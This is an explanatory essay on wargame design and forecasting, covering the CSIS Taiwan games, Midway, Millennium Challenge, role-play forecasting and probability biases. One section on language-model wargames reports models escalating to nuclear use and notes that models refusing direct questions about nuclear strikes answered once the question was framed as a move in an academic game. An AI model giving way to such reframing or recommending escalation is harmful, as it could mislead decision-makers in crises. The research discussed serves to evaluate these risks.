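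The organisers must also decide what each side can see. A game with one shared map is quick and easy to follow, but nobody can hide a fleet. To allow surprise, the organisers need separate rooms and referees who carry messages between them, which takes longer. Military Times' *In think tank's Taiwan war game, US beats China at high cost* describes a CSIS game in August 2022 that used two adjacent maps of the Pacific, one for each side's view of the war, with the ground battle in another room.

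Organisers also prepare injects, which are pieces of news they release during play. In a game about the island blockade, they might announce on the fourth day that a tanker has hit a mine. Making the announcement at the same point in every run lets them compare how different groups respond. They can instead wait until the players' moves would plausibly cause the event, which makes the story more sensible but the runs harder to compare. With too many injects, the players do little except react to the organisers. In a two-sided game, the opposing team supplies most of the surprises.

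### Adjudication

An experienced umpire can rule within seconds on anything the players think of. But another umpire might have ruled differently, and there would be no way to tell who was right. Written rules stay the same from run to run, and outsiders can criticise them. They take a long time to write, though, and a mistake in them affects every run.

Cancian and colleagues used rules to decide outcomes, and umpires handled only the situations that the rules did not cover. They based some rules on past operations and others on weapons data. For example, they used the Normandy, Okinawa and Falklands landings to estimate how fast China could land troops.

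To model Chinese missile attacks on American warships, for example, they used published figures to give one interceptor a 70 per cent chance of stopping an incoming missile. The ships fire two at each missile, so the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.3², or 91 per cent. The team then allowed for missiles that fail at launch or miss, for jamming and last-second defences, and for a 5 per cent chance of a catastrophic error on each side.

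The report uses a table to turn die rolls into missile hits on ships. For each salvo of 25 supersonic missiles, someone rolls a twenty-sided die. A roll of 1 to 6 means no hits, 7 to 13 means one, 14 to 17 means two, and 18 or 19 means three. A 20 destroys the whole group of ships. In the report's example, Chinese bombers fire four salvos at three ships. The rolls are 13, 3, 15 and 2, so each ship takes one hit and all three are put out of action.

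The table's precise figures rely on a guess about how well ships would defend themselves. In past attacks on warships that were alert and fighting back, 34 of 124 missiles hit, or 27 per cent, but in the base case an average of 7.4 per cent of supersonic missiles hit. Cancian and colleagues disclose this, and in some runs they raised the figure to 25 per cent for both sides. Weaker defences helped the Americans, because China had far more ships exposed.

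Official rules and secret data are not always better. In *Assassin's Mace*, a game that US war colleges use for teaching, an American F-35 fighter and a Chinese J-20 each have a 50 per cent chance of destroying the other when they attack. In most wars, air forces have lost fewer than one aircraft per hundred flights. The game's odds may not matter in a classroom, but they would ruin an estimate of losses. Before the AIM-9J air-to-air missile reached Vietnam, classified tests suggested it would hit 92 per cent of the time. Analysts later put the real figure at 13 per cent. An opinion piece in Defense One (2022) argued that too many defence games use outdated or inaccurate data.

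### Running it, debriefing and running it again

Each turn of the CSIS game covered three and a half days of war, so players could get through about three weeks of fighting in one day of play. But they had less control, because a commander could not change Tuesday's orders after seeing what happened on Monday if both days fell in the same turn.

Organisers debrief the players after the game because the written record shows what a team did, but only the players can explain what they feared or had misunderstood. Dougherty considers this the most important time for influencing policy, because people's interest fades quickly and tired organisers tend to relax. He also wants organisers to record players' complaints. In Urban Outbreak 2019, a US Naval War College game about an epidemic, some players disputed parts of the scenario that did not match their experience, even after experts had vouched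 for those parts. These players then overlooked resources that would have helped. Officials in a real epidemic might well do the same.

One run of a game can be badly misleading. In one CSIS game, the Chinese player tried to defend his own coast while invading Taiwan, and lost the whole invasion fleet in the first turn. If the team had stopped there, it would have concluded that an invasion was hopeless. In other runs, players chose better strategies and China did much better.

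Ideally, designers change one assumption at a time, so that they can see what difference it makes. Cancian and colleagues identified 25 variables. Even with only two settings for each, there are 2^25 combinations, or about 33.5 million. They therefore changed several at once in most runs and compared the results by judgement. They don't claim to have isolated causes. Two runs might differ only in how well Taiwan's army fights, yet one group may fire its missiles early and the other save them, simply because different people are playing. (How far 24 runs, or thousands played by language models, can support a numerical claim is a separate problem.)

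### What the 24 runs produced

In the base case, the team set every variable to the value it thought most likely. Taiwan resisted, the United States joined at once, and Japan allowed the use of its bases. The American JASSM-ER cruise missile had some ability to hit ships at sea, although public information left this in doubt. The team then changed these assumptions in both directions.

| Type of run | Number | Main assumptions | Result |
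|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3 | The most likely value of each variable | Two clear Chinese defeats and one stalemate leaning against China |
| Pessimistic | 18 or 19 | JASSM-ER useless against ships; often also a late US start or a weaker Taiwanese army | Three clear Chinese defeats; the rest stalemates |
| Optimistic | 2 | Several assumptions that favour the defenders | Two quick Chinese defeats |
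| Taiwan alone | 1 | No outside help | China reaches the presidential palace in Taipei after ten weeks |
| "Ragnarok" | 1 | Japan neutral and US bombers unable to play their part | Chinese victory |

The report gives two different figures for the number of pessimistic runs. One of them, 19, fits the total of 24 only if it includes the two extreme cases at the bottom of the table. The report also mentions 13 stalemates but lists 12, of which seven leaned against China, three leaned towards it and two could have gone either way.

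According to the summary, the defenders won "in most scenarios", but this is true only if the count includes stalemates that leaned against China. The team scored seven of the 24 runs as clear Chinese defeats and eight as stalemates of this kind, for a total of 15. Most runs stopped after three or four weeks of a war that might have lasted months, and although the game was built on rules, the staff judged who was ahead.

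Losses were heavy however the war went. In the three base runs, the United States lost between 168 and 372 aircraft, two aircraft carriers each time, and between 7 and 20 other large warships. About 90 per cent of the aircraft that the United States, Japan and Taiwan lost were destroyed on the ground. The strongest practical findings were that better training and fighters for American pilots made little difference, because missiles destroyed most of the aircraft before they took off, and that Japanese neutrality was close to decisive.

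"Ragnarok" is perhaps the most useful run, although the team considered it unlikely. China had failed to win outright in any run in which the United States took part, so the designers asked what an outright Chinese victory would require. To produce one, they had to keep American fighters out of Japan and stop American bombers from firing enough long-range missiles. A planner can now concentrate on preventing that combination without knowing how likely it is.

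Cancian and colleagues warn that modelling an invasion does not make it "inevitable or even probable". But they also write that the United States "will suffer" casualties in three weeks equal to about half its total from two decades of fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan. They omit the "if", as Kahn said specialists do. Task & Purpose, an American military news site, reported the figure as a "prediction".

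### The later CSIS games

The 2023 game left out decisions about escalation, but the team's later games included them. *Confronting Armageddon*, a 2024 report that appears in CSIS's *Wargaming and Scenarios*, added nuclear weapons to the Taiwan war and let the players decide whether to use them.

The next game, in July 2025, was about a blockade. It starts with Xi Jinping determined to change Taiwan's status and Chinese coastguard and militia crews boarding merchant ships, according to CSIS's *Report Launch*. The team ran it 26 times. In 21 runs, the team fixed how far each side would escalate, much as it had fixed Japan's decision in 2023, to make sure the games covered both mild and violent blockades. In the other five, players could escalate or back down as they liked, so the designers could see how one kind of blockade might turn into the other, though five is a small number of runs.

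### The Japanese games before Midway

Organisers can also spoil a game while it is running. The classic example is from early May 1942, when the Japanese navy rehearsed aboard the battleship *Yamato* for its coming operations, including an attack on Midway, an American-held island in the Pacific. Mitsuo Fuchida and Masatake Okumiya, two Japanese naval officers, told the story in *Midway* (1955).

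During the game, American aircraft from the island bombed the Japanese carriers. Okumiya, who was refereeing, rolled the dice and got nine hits, enough to sink the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*. Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki, who was in charge, cut the hits to three, so only the *Kaga* sank. When the games moved on to later operations in the South Pacific, the *Kaga* was back in play. In the real battle, on 4 June, American aircraft fatally damaged both ships and two more carriers.

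Historians disagree about how much this proves. Fuchida and Okumiya wrote after a defeat they blamed partly on their superiors' overconfidence, and Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully showed in *Shattered Sword* (2005) that Fuchida's account of the battle itself is unreliable in important places. Ugaki's ruling also has defenders, including Perla. Nine hits on moving ships was an unlikely result. In the real battle, dive-bombers from American carriers did the damage to the Japanese carriers, and the aircraft based on Midway hit none of them.

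The more serious failure may have been not acting on a warning. According to Fuchida and Okumiya, Ugaki asked what the carrier force would do if an American fleet appeared while its aircraft were away bombing the island, and got a vague answer. The fleet commander, Admiral Yamamoto, wanted half the aircraft kept ready to attack ships. On the morning of the battle, the carrier force's commander ordered those aircraft rearmed for a second strike on the island, before he knew American carriers were nearby.

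A referee can have a good reason to overrule the dice, such as letting the players practise the next phase, but should keep the original result on record and have someone work out how to respond to it. The Japanese staff could easily have used their game to work out what to do if they lost two carriers, but they didn't.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

In the summer of 2002, the US Joint Forces Command held an exercise called Millennium Challenge to test new ideas about fast, high-technology warfare. It cost about $250 million, involved some 13,500 people, and combined computer simulation with live manoeuvres. General William Kernan, who led the command, told reporters beforehand that the opposing side would be free to win.

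Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the forces of an imaginary state in the Persian Gulf. He expected the Americans to intercept his communications, so he sent orders by motorcycle. When the American fleet came close, he attacked it with a mass of missiles and small boats and sank at least sixteen simulated ships, including an aircraft carrier.

The controllers refloated the fleet and restarted the exercise. According to Van Riper, they then told him to leave his air defence radars where the Americans could destroy them and not to fire on aircraft bringing in troops. He stopped commanding his side and later complained publicly that the exercise had followed a script.

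The organisers' defence of the restart is reasonable. Thousands of troops were waiting to carry out live manoeuvres and would have had nothing to do if the fleet had stayed sunk after the first day. General Peter Pace, then vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that it was better to return the "killed" forces to the game and get another thirteen days of experiments out of them. Kernan added that peacetime rules had kept the ships closer to shore than a real commander would have put them.

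None of this excuses the later restrictions. The command conceded in its final report that the opposing side was "constrained to the point where the end state was scripted". An exercise like that can still train staff and test whether radios work together, but it can't show that the new ideas would defeat a clever enemy, because the organisers have taken away the enemy's best moves.

When the Chinese fleet sank in the first turn of a CSIS game, the team kept the result and played again on another day. An exercise that costs $250 million and uses real troops is run only once, so its organisers have much more reason to intervene to keep it going after an early defeat.

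### Can a game test anything?

Professional wargamers disagree about whether a game can test an idea. McGrady argues in War on the Rocks that games are about "understanding, not knowledge". He describes them as messy, unrepeatable events that are experiments only if someone painstakingly designs them that way. He thinks they help people find ideas and dangers they had missed. Analysts should then check the ideas with calculations, and the armed forces should try them out in exercises with real equipment. Perla calls this sequence the cycle of research.

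Jon Compton, a Pentagon analyst, thinks games can do more. He wants designers to build models from evidence, have experts check them, and let a small group play the game repeatedly. Cancian and colleagues followed his approach.

Some political scientists run games as experiments. Erik Lin-Greenberg had groups play through similar crises in which the enemy shot down either a drone or an aircraft with a crew. Players tended to retaliate less for the drone. Because he changed only the type of aircraft and compared many groups, he could reasonably attribute the difference to that change. But he was testing how people react to a loss, which is a much narrower question than who would win a war.

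The two camps disagree less than they seem to. McGrady says that players can learn from a game that the enemy may attack their supplies, but not how many tons a port must unload each day. The CSIS game calculates how many tons China could land in each turn, but Cancian and colleagues say that such figures come from the models behind the game, and they warn against presenting them as insights from play. The players' contribution was to choose strategies, including some that the designers had not thought of. Both camps also despise discussion meetings that are presented as wargames, and Dougherty suspects that some of the pandemic "exercises" before COVID-19 were such meetings.

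Cancian and colleagues blame most bad conclusions on using a game for a purpose it was not built for. A game meant to teach officers can still teach them well if its rules are crude and guarantee both sides a chance of winning. If someone later quotes its result as evidence about a war, those features become faults.

### What the GAO found

The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the Defense Department's wargames in April 2023. Its report, *Defense Analysis* (2023), found that none of the five military services had set standard education or qualifications for the people who design and run wargames. The department also stored game results in systems that did not share data, so a team could plan a game without knowing that another office had run a similar one or was about to.

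Outside contractors and research centres do much of the Pentagon's wargaming, and officials had not assessed the risks of relying on them. GAO identified 13 principles that defence organisations use to maintain the quality of their games, and made ten recommendations. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Needs to Do Better Job of Tracking Wargames, Report Finds* reported that the Pentagon agreed with the recommendations.

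War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* points out that the department has best practices for games but may not follow them. These practices include adjudicating games properly and running them in series instead of as single events. The article reports that senior leaders have complained of too little initial research, flawed designs and unsound adjudication. Without trained designers and shared records, the department has trouble finding such faults before someone uses the results to choose a weapon or a war plan.

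## What the outcome of a game shows

Officials who pay for a wargame usually want to know whether the real crisis would go the same way. The best evidence that it might comes from the forecasting researcher Kesten Green. His *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (2004) compared three ways of predicting the decisions people had made in eight real conflicts. Groups of students who acted out the conflicts reached the real decision in 62 per cent of 105 attempts. Game theorists, who study strategic choices mathematically, got 31 per cent of their 102 forecasts right. Other students, who read about the conflicts and used their own judgement, got 32 per cent of 357 right.

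### Green's experiments

The method comes from an earlier study of six conflicts, Green's *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002). Each conflict involved a few decision-makers with much at stake, and Green picked ones that the participants were unlikely to recognise. Participants read a description of the conflict and a short list of possible decisions. In the role-plays, each person also played a part, and the group argued until it reached a decision, which counted as one forecast. The role-plays produced 158 forecasts from 933 people, or about six people per forecast.

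The forecasting researcher Scott Armstrong reviewed the study. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, gives the results for each conflict:

| Conflict | Right by unaided judgement | Right by role-play |
|---|---|---|
| Artists and a government, over financial support | 5% | 29% |
| A manufacturer's proposal for sharing distribution | 5% | 75% |
| American football owners and players, over revenue | 27% | 60% |
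| Steel company managers, over an investment | 29% | 59% |
| A drug company's board, over one of its drugs | 34% | 76% |
| Nurses and hospital management, over pay | 68% | 82% |

The role-players did better in every conflict, but their scores are less impressive than they look because the lists of options were short. Armstrong excluded the drug company case because it involved no interaction between opposing groups. In the other five, random guessing would have been right 28 per cent of the time, which was also the game theorists' score, while the role-players scored 61 per cent. Judging by his figures, the artists' list had six options and the others had three or four. The role-players' 29 per cent in the artists' case was therefore better than guessing, but a planner who had run that role-play once would probably have got the wrong answer.

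Armstrong was not a neutral reviewer, because he had long recommended role-playing and four of the six conflicts came from his own research. But he makes a reasonable case that the comparison favoured the game theorists, because they had all volunteered, while many of the role-players were students in a class who may not have taken the exercise seriously.

Green thinks role-playing works because it keeps the complexity and emotion that a game theorist has to strip out. He describes an exercise at Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company. Its executives role-played the managers of rival generators before the government broke up the state-owned generator in 1999. The players behaved so differently from what the executives expected of the market that the company ignored the exercise. One of its managers later said the exercise had "already foretold the future, as we were to find out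 to our cost".

### From a pay dispute to a catastrophe

Green's results are a good reason to use role-play to forecast what a few negotiators will decide in a dispute that has already begun. They are much weaker support for using it to make predictions about rare disasters.

All of his role-plays started from real conflicts, so he could compare what the game said would happen in that situation with what did happen. A game about a blockade cannot be scored this way unless a blockade occurs. He also knew how each conflict had ended, so he could make sure the list of possible decisions included the real one. A ministry that lists the possible outcomes of an unprecedented crisis may leave out the one that happens.

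Green had only eight conflicts, which is another limit. Running the nurses' dispute again shows how consistently students behave in that dispute, but researchers need new conflicts to test whether the method works elsewhere. Picking the right decision from three or four is also much easier than telling a 1 per cent chance from a 0.1 per cent chance. A researcher would need hundreds of conflicts to check whether outcomes given a 1 per cent chance happen about one time in a hundred.

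Some people treat the share of runs that end in a certain way as the probability of that ending. Armstrong gives one example that supports them, a negotiation over journal royalties between the International Institute of Forecasters and the publisher John Wiley. People using unaided judgement put the chance that the contract would be cancelled at 12 per cent, while the estimate from the role-plays was 42 per cent. The contract was cancelled, which gives the role-plays a Brier score of 0.34 and the unaided judges 0.77, where lower is better.

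One negotiation can't show that 42 per cent was correct, but Armstrong's practical advice doesn't depend on that figure being right. He thought both sides should have taken steps to avoid a costly cancellation, even though agreement was more likely.

### Old games and later wars

Military games have a longer but much messier record. John Curry, a lecturer at Bath Spa University, has spent ten years collecting and republishing old professional wargames. In *Professional Wargaming* (2020), he compared a sample of declassified games with what happened in later wars and found significant errors.

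Some designers ignored past experience. In 1896, four decades after the Charge of the Light Brigade, the British War Office told its umpires that a frontal cavalry attack on guns would bring heavy losses but "should not be considered impracticable". Fred Jane's naval game, which officers played widely from 1898 to 1918, did not allow a single hit to destroy a large warship. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, fires that spread to the ammunition destroyed three of the Royal Navy's largest ships and killed 3,309 sailors.

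Curry doesn't estimate how often professional games go wrong, and he considers wargames invaluable despite their errors. Players may still learn a sound lesson from a game with a bad rule. But Curry's examples are a good reason not to trust a result just because an official body wrote the rules.

Wargamers most often cite the US Naval War College's games between the world wars as their success. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in World War II, told the college that its officers had played out the war with Japan in so many ways that nothing had surprised him except the kamikaze attacks. In *Wargames & the Scientific Method*, Murphy (2017), a US Air Force officer, sees "a degree of hyperbole" in this claim, even though he believes that games can test hypotheses.

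Curry's comparison suggests that the games differed substantially from the real war. The college's 1936 rules and scenarios assumed a decisive daytime gun battle between the largest ships, with aircraft in a minor role and no convoys. In the war, aircraft dominated, most gun battles took place at night, and convoys were important. The rules also left out Japan's Long Lance torpedo, which had a range of about 20 kilometres and was not understood by the Americans until 1943. Curry doesn't blame the designers for this omission, since nobody had told them about the weapon. He also points out that rules have to cover battles the designers think unlikely, so the rules are an imperfect guide to what the players learned.

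Even if Nimitz was exactly right, the games prepared officers well for the war but did not predict it. When officers play a war in enough different ways, somebody will see almost everything that later happens, along with much that doesn't. A commander who has already lost a fleet to some tactic in a game may react faster when he meets it at sea, but he could not have learned from the games which version of the war to expect.

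### The SIGMA games and the games nobody remembers

The SIGMA games on Vietnam come closer to a forecast. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff ran the series in the 1960s, with senior officials among the players. In two games in 1964, the American side put increasing military pressure on North Vietnam to make it stop supporting the insurgency in the South. According to H. R. McMaster's *Dereliction of Duty* (1997), the pressure did not work, and the American side was drawn towards a large ground war. President Johnson began sustained bombing in March 1965, and the real war took much the same course.

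Because the bombing happened, historians can compare its results with what the players expected, and the players were right on the main point. It is harder to say how much the games contributed to that judgment. American officials played North Vietnam, using what their government already knew. George Ball, the under secretary of state, reached a similar conclusion in an October 1964 memorandum without playing a game. The games may mainly have brought out what sceptics in the government already believed.

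SIGMA and the Naval War College games are famous because they seemed to come true. Suppose that armed forces ran 200 games in a decade, and that each had a 5 per cent chance of closely resembling some later event by luck. About ten would seem to have predicted one. Nobody knows how many games turned out badly wrong. Many are still classified, and government auditors found in 2023 that the Pentagon stores its results in systems that don't share data.

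A fair test would require someone to list the games before knowing what happened next and record what each team expected to follow from its starting condition. Analysts could then score the games whose starting conditions came about. They would need to interpret expectations that proved wrong carefully. If players lose a convoy and the navy responds by improving its escorts, real convoys may get through because of the game.

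### What 24 runs can rule out

Repeating a game many times can still miss a rare outcome. CSIS played its first Taiwan game 24 times, which is a lot for a game with human players. If an outcome has a 5 per cent chance in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of never seeing it in 24 runs is 0.95^24, or about 29 per cent.

The earlier calculation for eighty years without a disaster also applies to repeated runs of a game. If an outcome never appears in 24 runs, its chance per run could still be as high as about 12 per cent. The table gives the corresponding limit for other numbers of runs.

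| Runs in which the outcome never appears | Highest chance per run that is still consistent with this (95% bound) | Chance of missing a 5% outcome entirely |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 86% |
| 24 | 12% | 29% |
| 59 | 5% | 5% |
| 299 | 1% | Almost zero |

The first row applies to the CSIS base case, which the team played only three times. All of these limits are optimistic, because they are calculated as if every run were an independent trial of the same game. In practice, teams change their assumptions between runs, and some of the same people play again.

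If an outcome is common across runs of a game, uncertainty about how likely the starting condition is usually matters more than the number of runs. Suppose half the runs end in disaster, and the crisis that starts the game has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year. The yearly risk of disaster by that route is 0.5 per cent. A newspaper that reported a 50 per cent chance of disaster would overstate the yearly risk by a factor of a hundred.

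Suppose 12 of 24 runs of a crisis game end in disaster. The 95 per cent interval for the chance of disaster per run is 29 to 71 per cent, a factor of about 2.4. If experts' estimates of the chance of the crisis happening range from 0.1 to 3 per cent a year, they differ by a factor of 30. Multiplying the two ranges gives a yearly risk of disaster between 0.03 and 2.1 per cent. With 240 runs, half of them ending in disaster, the range would only narrow to between 0.04 and 1.7 per cent. The money for the extra runs would be better spent on finding out what might cause the crisis.

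### Games between language models

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made it easy to run a game hundreds of times without human players. The best-known example, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), used only 21 games, in which three models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, a smaller weapon meant for the battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games. The 95 per cent figure soon appeared in headlines, including Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games*.

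That percentage depended heavily on the rules. Twelve of the games had a deadline. One of the models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Based on Payne's match records, that is one case in six without a deadline and eight in eight with one, if both sides count when the model played itself. Payne cautions that each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so differences between the scenarios may explain some of the gap.

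Payne also included a rule for accidents, which occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more extreme one. This rule led to two of the three all-out nuclear wars in his games, and a model's own choice led to the other. Without the rule, he might have reported only one.

League and Dawson (2026) got a very different result in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* They put two nuclear-armed countries with an old border dispute into a military crisis and let the models playing them set their own aims. The models avoided war, and avoided it again when League and Dawson gave one country, Red, new tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers then told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons.

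League and Dawson suspect that the aims a designer sets do more to cause escalation than the models' own tendencies. But they ran each version only a few times, and their game also differed from Payne's in letting the models propose any move instead of choosing from a menu. They say they don't know which difference mattered. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, writing in War on the Rocks, had blamed the models' training texts, which they think contain far more about coercion and deterrence than about calming a crisis. Both explanations could be partly right.

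An older experiment supports the same point, though the comparison is loose. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Schneider and colleagues, 2024) tested five earlier models in a different game. All five escalated in some form, but they rarely used nuclear weapons. Payne's later games changed both the models and the rules, so nobody can say how much of the difference in nuclear use came from either.

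Researchers have learned more by changing one thing at a time. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), models repeatedly chose between attacking and doing nothing, and adding a third player raised the probability of war by 16.3 percentage points. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Touchent gave nine models the same nine rounds of an escalating crisis and asked for the tenth move, varying only the language of the prompt. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) summarises Touchent's result as showing that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Several models had refused to answer when Touchent asked them directly about nuclear use, but all nine took part when the question was presented as a move in an academic game.

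The frequency of nuclear war in such a game therefore reflects its particular models, rules and wording. If Payne ran his program 10,000 times and got 95 per cent again, the sampling error would be less than half a percentage point. He would know precisely how those models behave under those rules but nothing more about how likely a government is to use a nuclear weapon. Semafor's report on his work, *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026), made this point, noting that the governments in his scenarios often faced a first strike or annihilation.

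Panda and Reddie call it a "category error" to treat games played only by models as wargames, because they regard wargaming as a way to study how people think. In *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* (2026), Cohen argues that even a model that could mirror human decisions would not capture how strange people are. Payne himself says that such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against what they know of human reasoning. *GPS-Bench* (2026) cites a review of 35 studies that used language models to simulate people, 15 of which checked their simulations only for plausibility.

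These games do resemble one real situation, in which a government asks a language model for advice in a crisis. That model's behaviour in a game would be relevant evidence, especially if the testers used the government's own instructions and data. Riedl and Matlin (2026), in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, think the proper use of open-ended games today is to stress-test models that might influence decisions.

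For anything else, they argue that no game that relies on language models should inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case. This is a structured argument, with evidence that outsiders can check, that the game is safe to use for that purpose. They are especially worried about games in which models both play and adjudicate, because the models' output then determines both what a country attempts and what happens as a result. The referee's rulings could make a crisis worse even if the players were cautious.

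Few games with human players are likely to pass such a test. League and Dawson say that most of the games they have reviewed that were described as analytic lack adequate statistics and controls. But people rarely quote the result of a game played by six officers to the nearest percentage point. A model can play the same game thousands of times overnight, and a minister may see the resulting percentage without asking who wrote the rules.

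### What a single run can establish

One run of a game is enough to show that an outcome is possible under the rules, however often it occurs. If the players on the blockaded island run out of fuel in the second week, the ministry should find out how it happened and whether the real island could run out in the same way. It has to check because the rules can be wrong. Under the War Office's 1896 rules, cavalry could successfully charge a line of guns, so an officer who saw this happen in a game would have learned something false.

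A gap in a plan is easier to confirm. Suppose the players in a blockade game decide to bring fuel ashore at a small fishing harbour, then discover that the plan provides no pumps there. Someone can confirm this the next day by reading the plan and visiting the harbour. That check doesn't depend on whether the umpire was too generous to the enemy's submarines, or whether the blockade will ever happen.

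Games are perhaps most reliable when they reveal a disagreement about who decides. If the harbour master and the naval commander each think they have sole authority to close the port, they will probably think so in a real emergency too. To find this out, the organisers only need to have invited the people who hold those jobs. A lawyer can then check who is right, and if no law covers the question, the government can settle it before anyone has to close the port.

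## Why a detailed scenario seems likelier than it is

People who spend a day playing a wargame about a blockade, or who read a well-written scenario of one, come away with a detailed story of how the blockade began, which tankers turned back, and when the fuel ran out. Since the 1970s, psychologists have found that such detail can raise people's estimates of how likely an event is, even when it should lower them.

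### Adding a cause

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment they ran at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most of the 115 participants were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and the same suspension.

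The second event can't be likelier than the first, because every future with an invasion and a suspension is also a future with a suspension. In symbols, P(A and B) can never exceed P(B). But the group that read about the invasion gave an average estimate of 0.47 per cent, more than three times the other group's 0.14 per cent. Tversky and Kahneman call this kind of mistake a conjunction error, and they found it in other questions about 1983 too:

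| Event in 1983 | Who answered | Added cause | Estimate for the event alone | Estimate with the cause added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend relations | Forecasters | Russia invades Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30 per cent | Forecasters | Oil prices rise dramatically | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | Students | An earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |

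They argue that this happens because people find it easier to judge how likely a cause is to produce an effect than how likely both are to happen. An invasion of Poland was unlikely, but it might well have led to a break in relations, and that fairly high conditional probability raises people's estimate for the whole story. People can make the same mistake with the blockade game by treating the chance of war after a blockade as the chance that both will happen.

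The best-known version of the experiment concerns Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Of 142 students, 85 per cent thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. Critics have objected that the students may have read "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist", which would make their answer reasonable. When Tversky and Kahneman changed the wording to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57 per cent of a new group still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely.

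The objection doesn't apply to the forecasters in Istanbul. Eliezer Yudkowsky points out in *Conjunction Fallacy* that each group saw only one statement, so nobody could have read "suspension" as "suspension without an invasion". He concludes that people who read futurists should count the details in a prediction.

Expert knowledge did little to prevent this mistake. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 physicians to rank symptoms by how likely patients with particular illnesses were to have them. In 91 per cent of direct comparisons, the physicians ranked a common and an unusual symptom together as likelier than the unusual symptom alone. Training in statistics helped more. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, only 36 per cent made the mistake about Linda when they rated both statements side by side. But a minister who reads a scenario usually sees only the detailed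 version, with nothing to compare it to.

The Istanbul result doesn't show which group was closer to the truth. The estimate of 0.47 per cent may have been too high, or the forecasters who saw only the suspension may have guessed too low because they didn't think of Poland. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they object to using scenarios as the main way of estimating a probability.

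### Splitting an event into parts

A planner can also raise an estimate by listing the ways an event could happen. *Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) calls this unpacking. In one of its experiments, Stanford students estimated that 58 per cent of American deaths had natural causes. Other students judged the parts separately and gave 22 per cent to heart disease, 18 per cent to cancer and 33 per cent to other natural causes, a total of 73 per cent.

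According to their theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events. A person weighs the evidence that comes to mind for a hypothesis H against the evidence for its alternative A:

judged P(H) = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

Here s stands for "support", the strength of that evidence. Suppose an official is estimating the chance that the island will face a war this decade, and "war" has a support of 2 and "no war" a support of 8. He puts the chance at 2/10, or 20 per cent. A colleague then asks him about "war after a blockade" and "war after a collision at sea". Each reminds him of different evidence and has a support of 1.5, so the total for war rises to 3 and his estimate to 3/11, or 27 per cent, even though nothing about the neighbour has changed.

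Unpacking the peaceful outcome has the opposite effect. If the colleague had asked about ways peace might last, such as trade, an ally's warnings or a change of government, the support for "no war" might have risen to 10. The estimate for war would then have fallen to 2/12, or 17 per cent. A report that describes six routes to disaster and groups everything else under "no crisis" therefore makes disaster seem likelier to its readers.

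People might take the list as a hint, since an experimenter who mentions cancer presumably has a reason. Tversky and Koehler tested this by asking students to take the last digit of their telephone number and estimate what percentage of couples had that many children. The students knew the number was arbitrary, but their average answers for the different digits still added up to well over 100 per cent.

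A higher estimate can be more accurate. More than nine in ten American deaths at the time had natural causes, so the students who judged the parts were closer to the truth than those who judged the whole. Unpacking an event improves estimates when people have forgotten some of the ways it can happen, but inflates them when people had already allowed for those ways.

People tend to give too little weight to possibilities that aren't listed. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start, and they assigned about 8 per cent of failures to "all other problems". Another group saw the diagram without several major branches, including the ignition system. That group should have assigned about 47 per cent to "all other problems" to cover the missing branches, but gave only 14 per cent. Experienced mechanics made a similar mistake.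 Someone who reads a list of five national emergencies may likewise give too little thought to a sixth that isn't on it.

### Imagining and explaining an outcome

Even briefly imagining an event can make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978). Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory did. Carroll attributes this to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely an event is by how easily it comes to mind.

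Earlier researchers had a different explanation. In 1977 Lee Ross and colleagues gave people a real patient's case history and asked them to explain a later event, such as the patient's suicide. The researchers then told participants that the event was hypothetical and that nobody knew what had happened. Participants still thought the event they had explained was more likely. Ross's team thought participants had built causal links between the history and the event and could not easily discard them. But when Carroll asked some of his students to explain the outcome as well as imagine it, explaining it did not increase the effect.

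Derek Koehler reviewed both kinds of experiment in 1991 and concluded that any task in which people treat a hypothesis as true for a while makes them more confident in it. If he is right, wargames are especially likely to have this effect, because players spend hours treating the starting condition as true.

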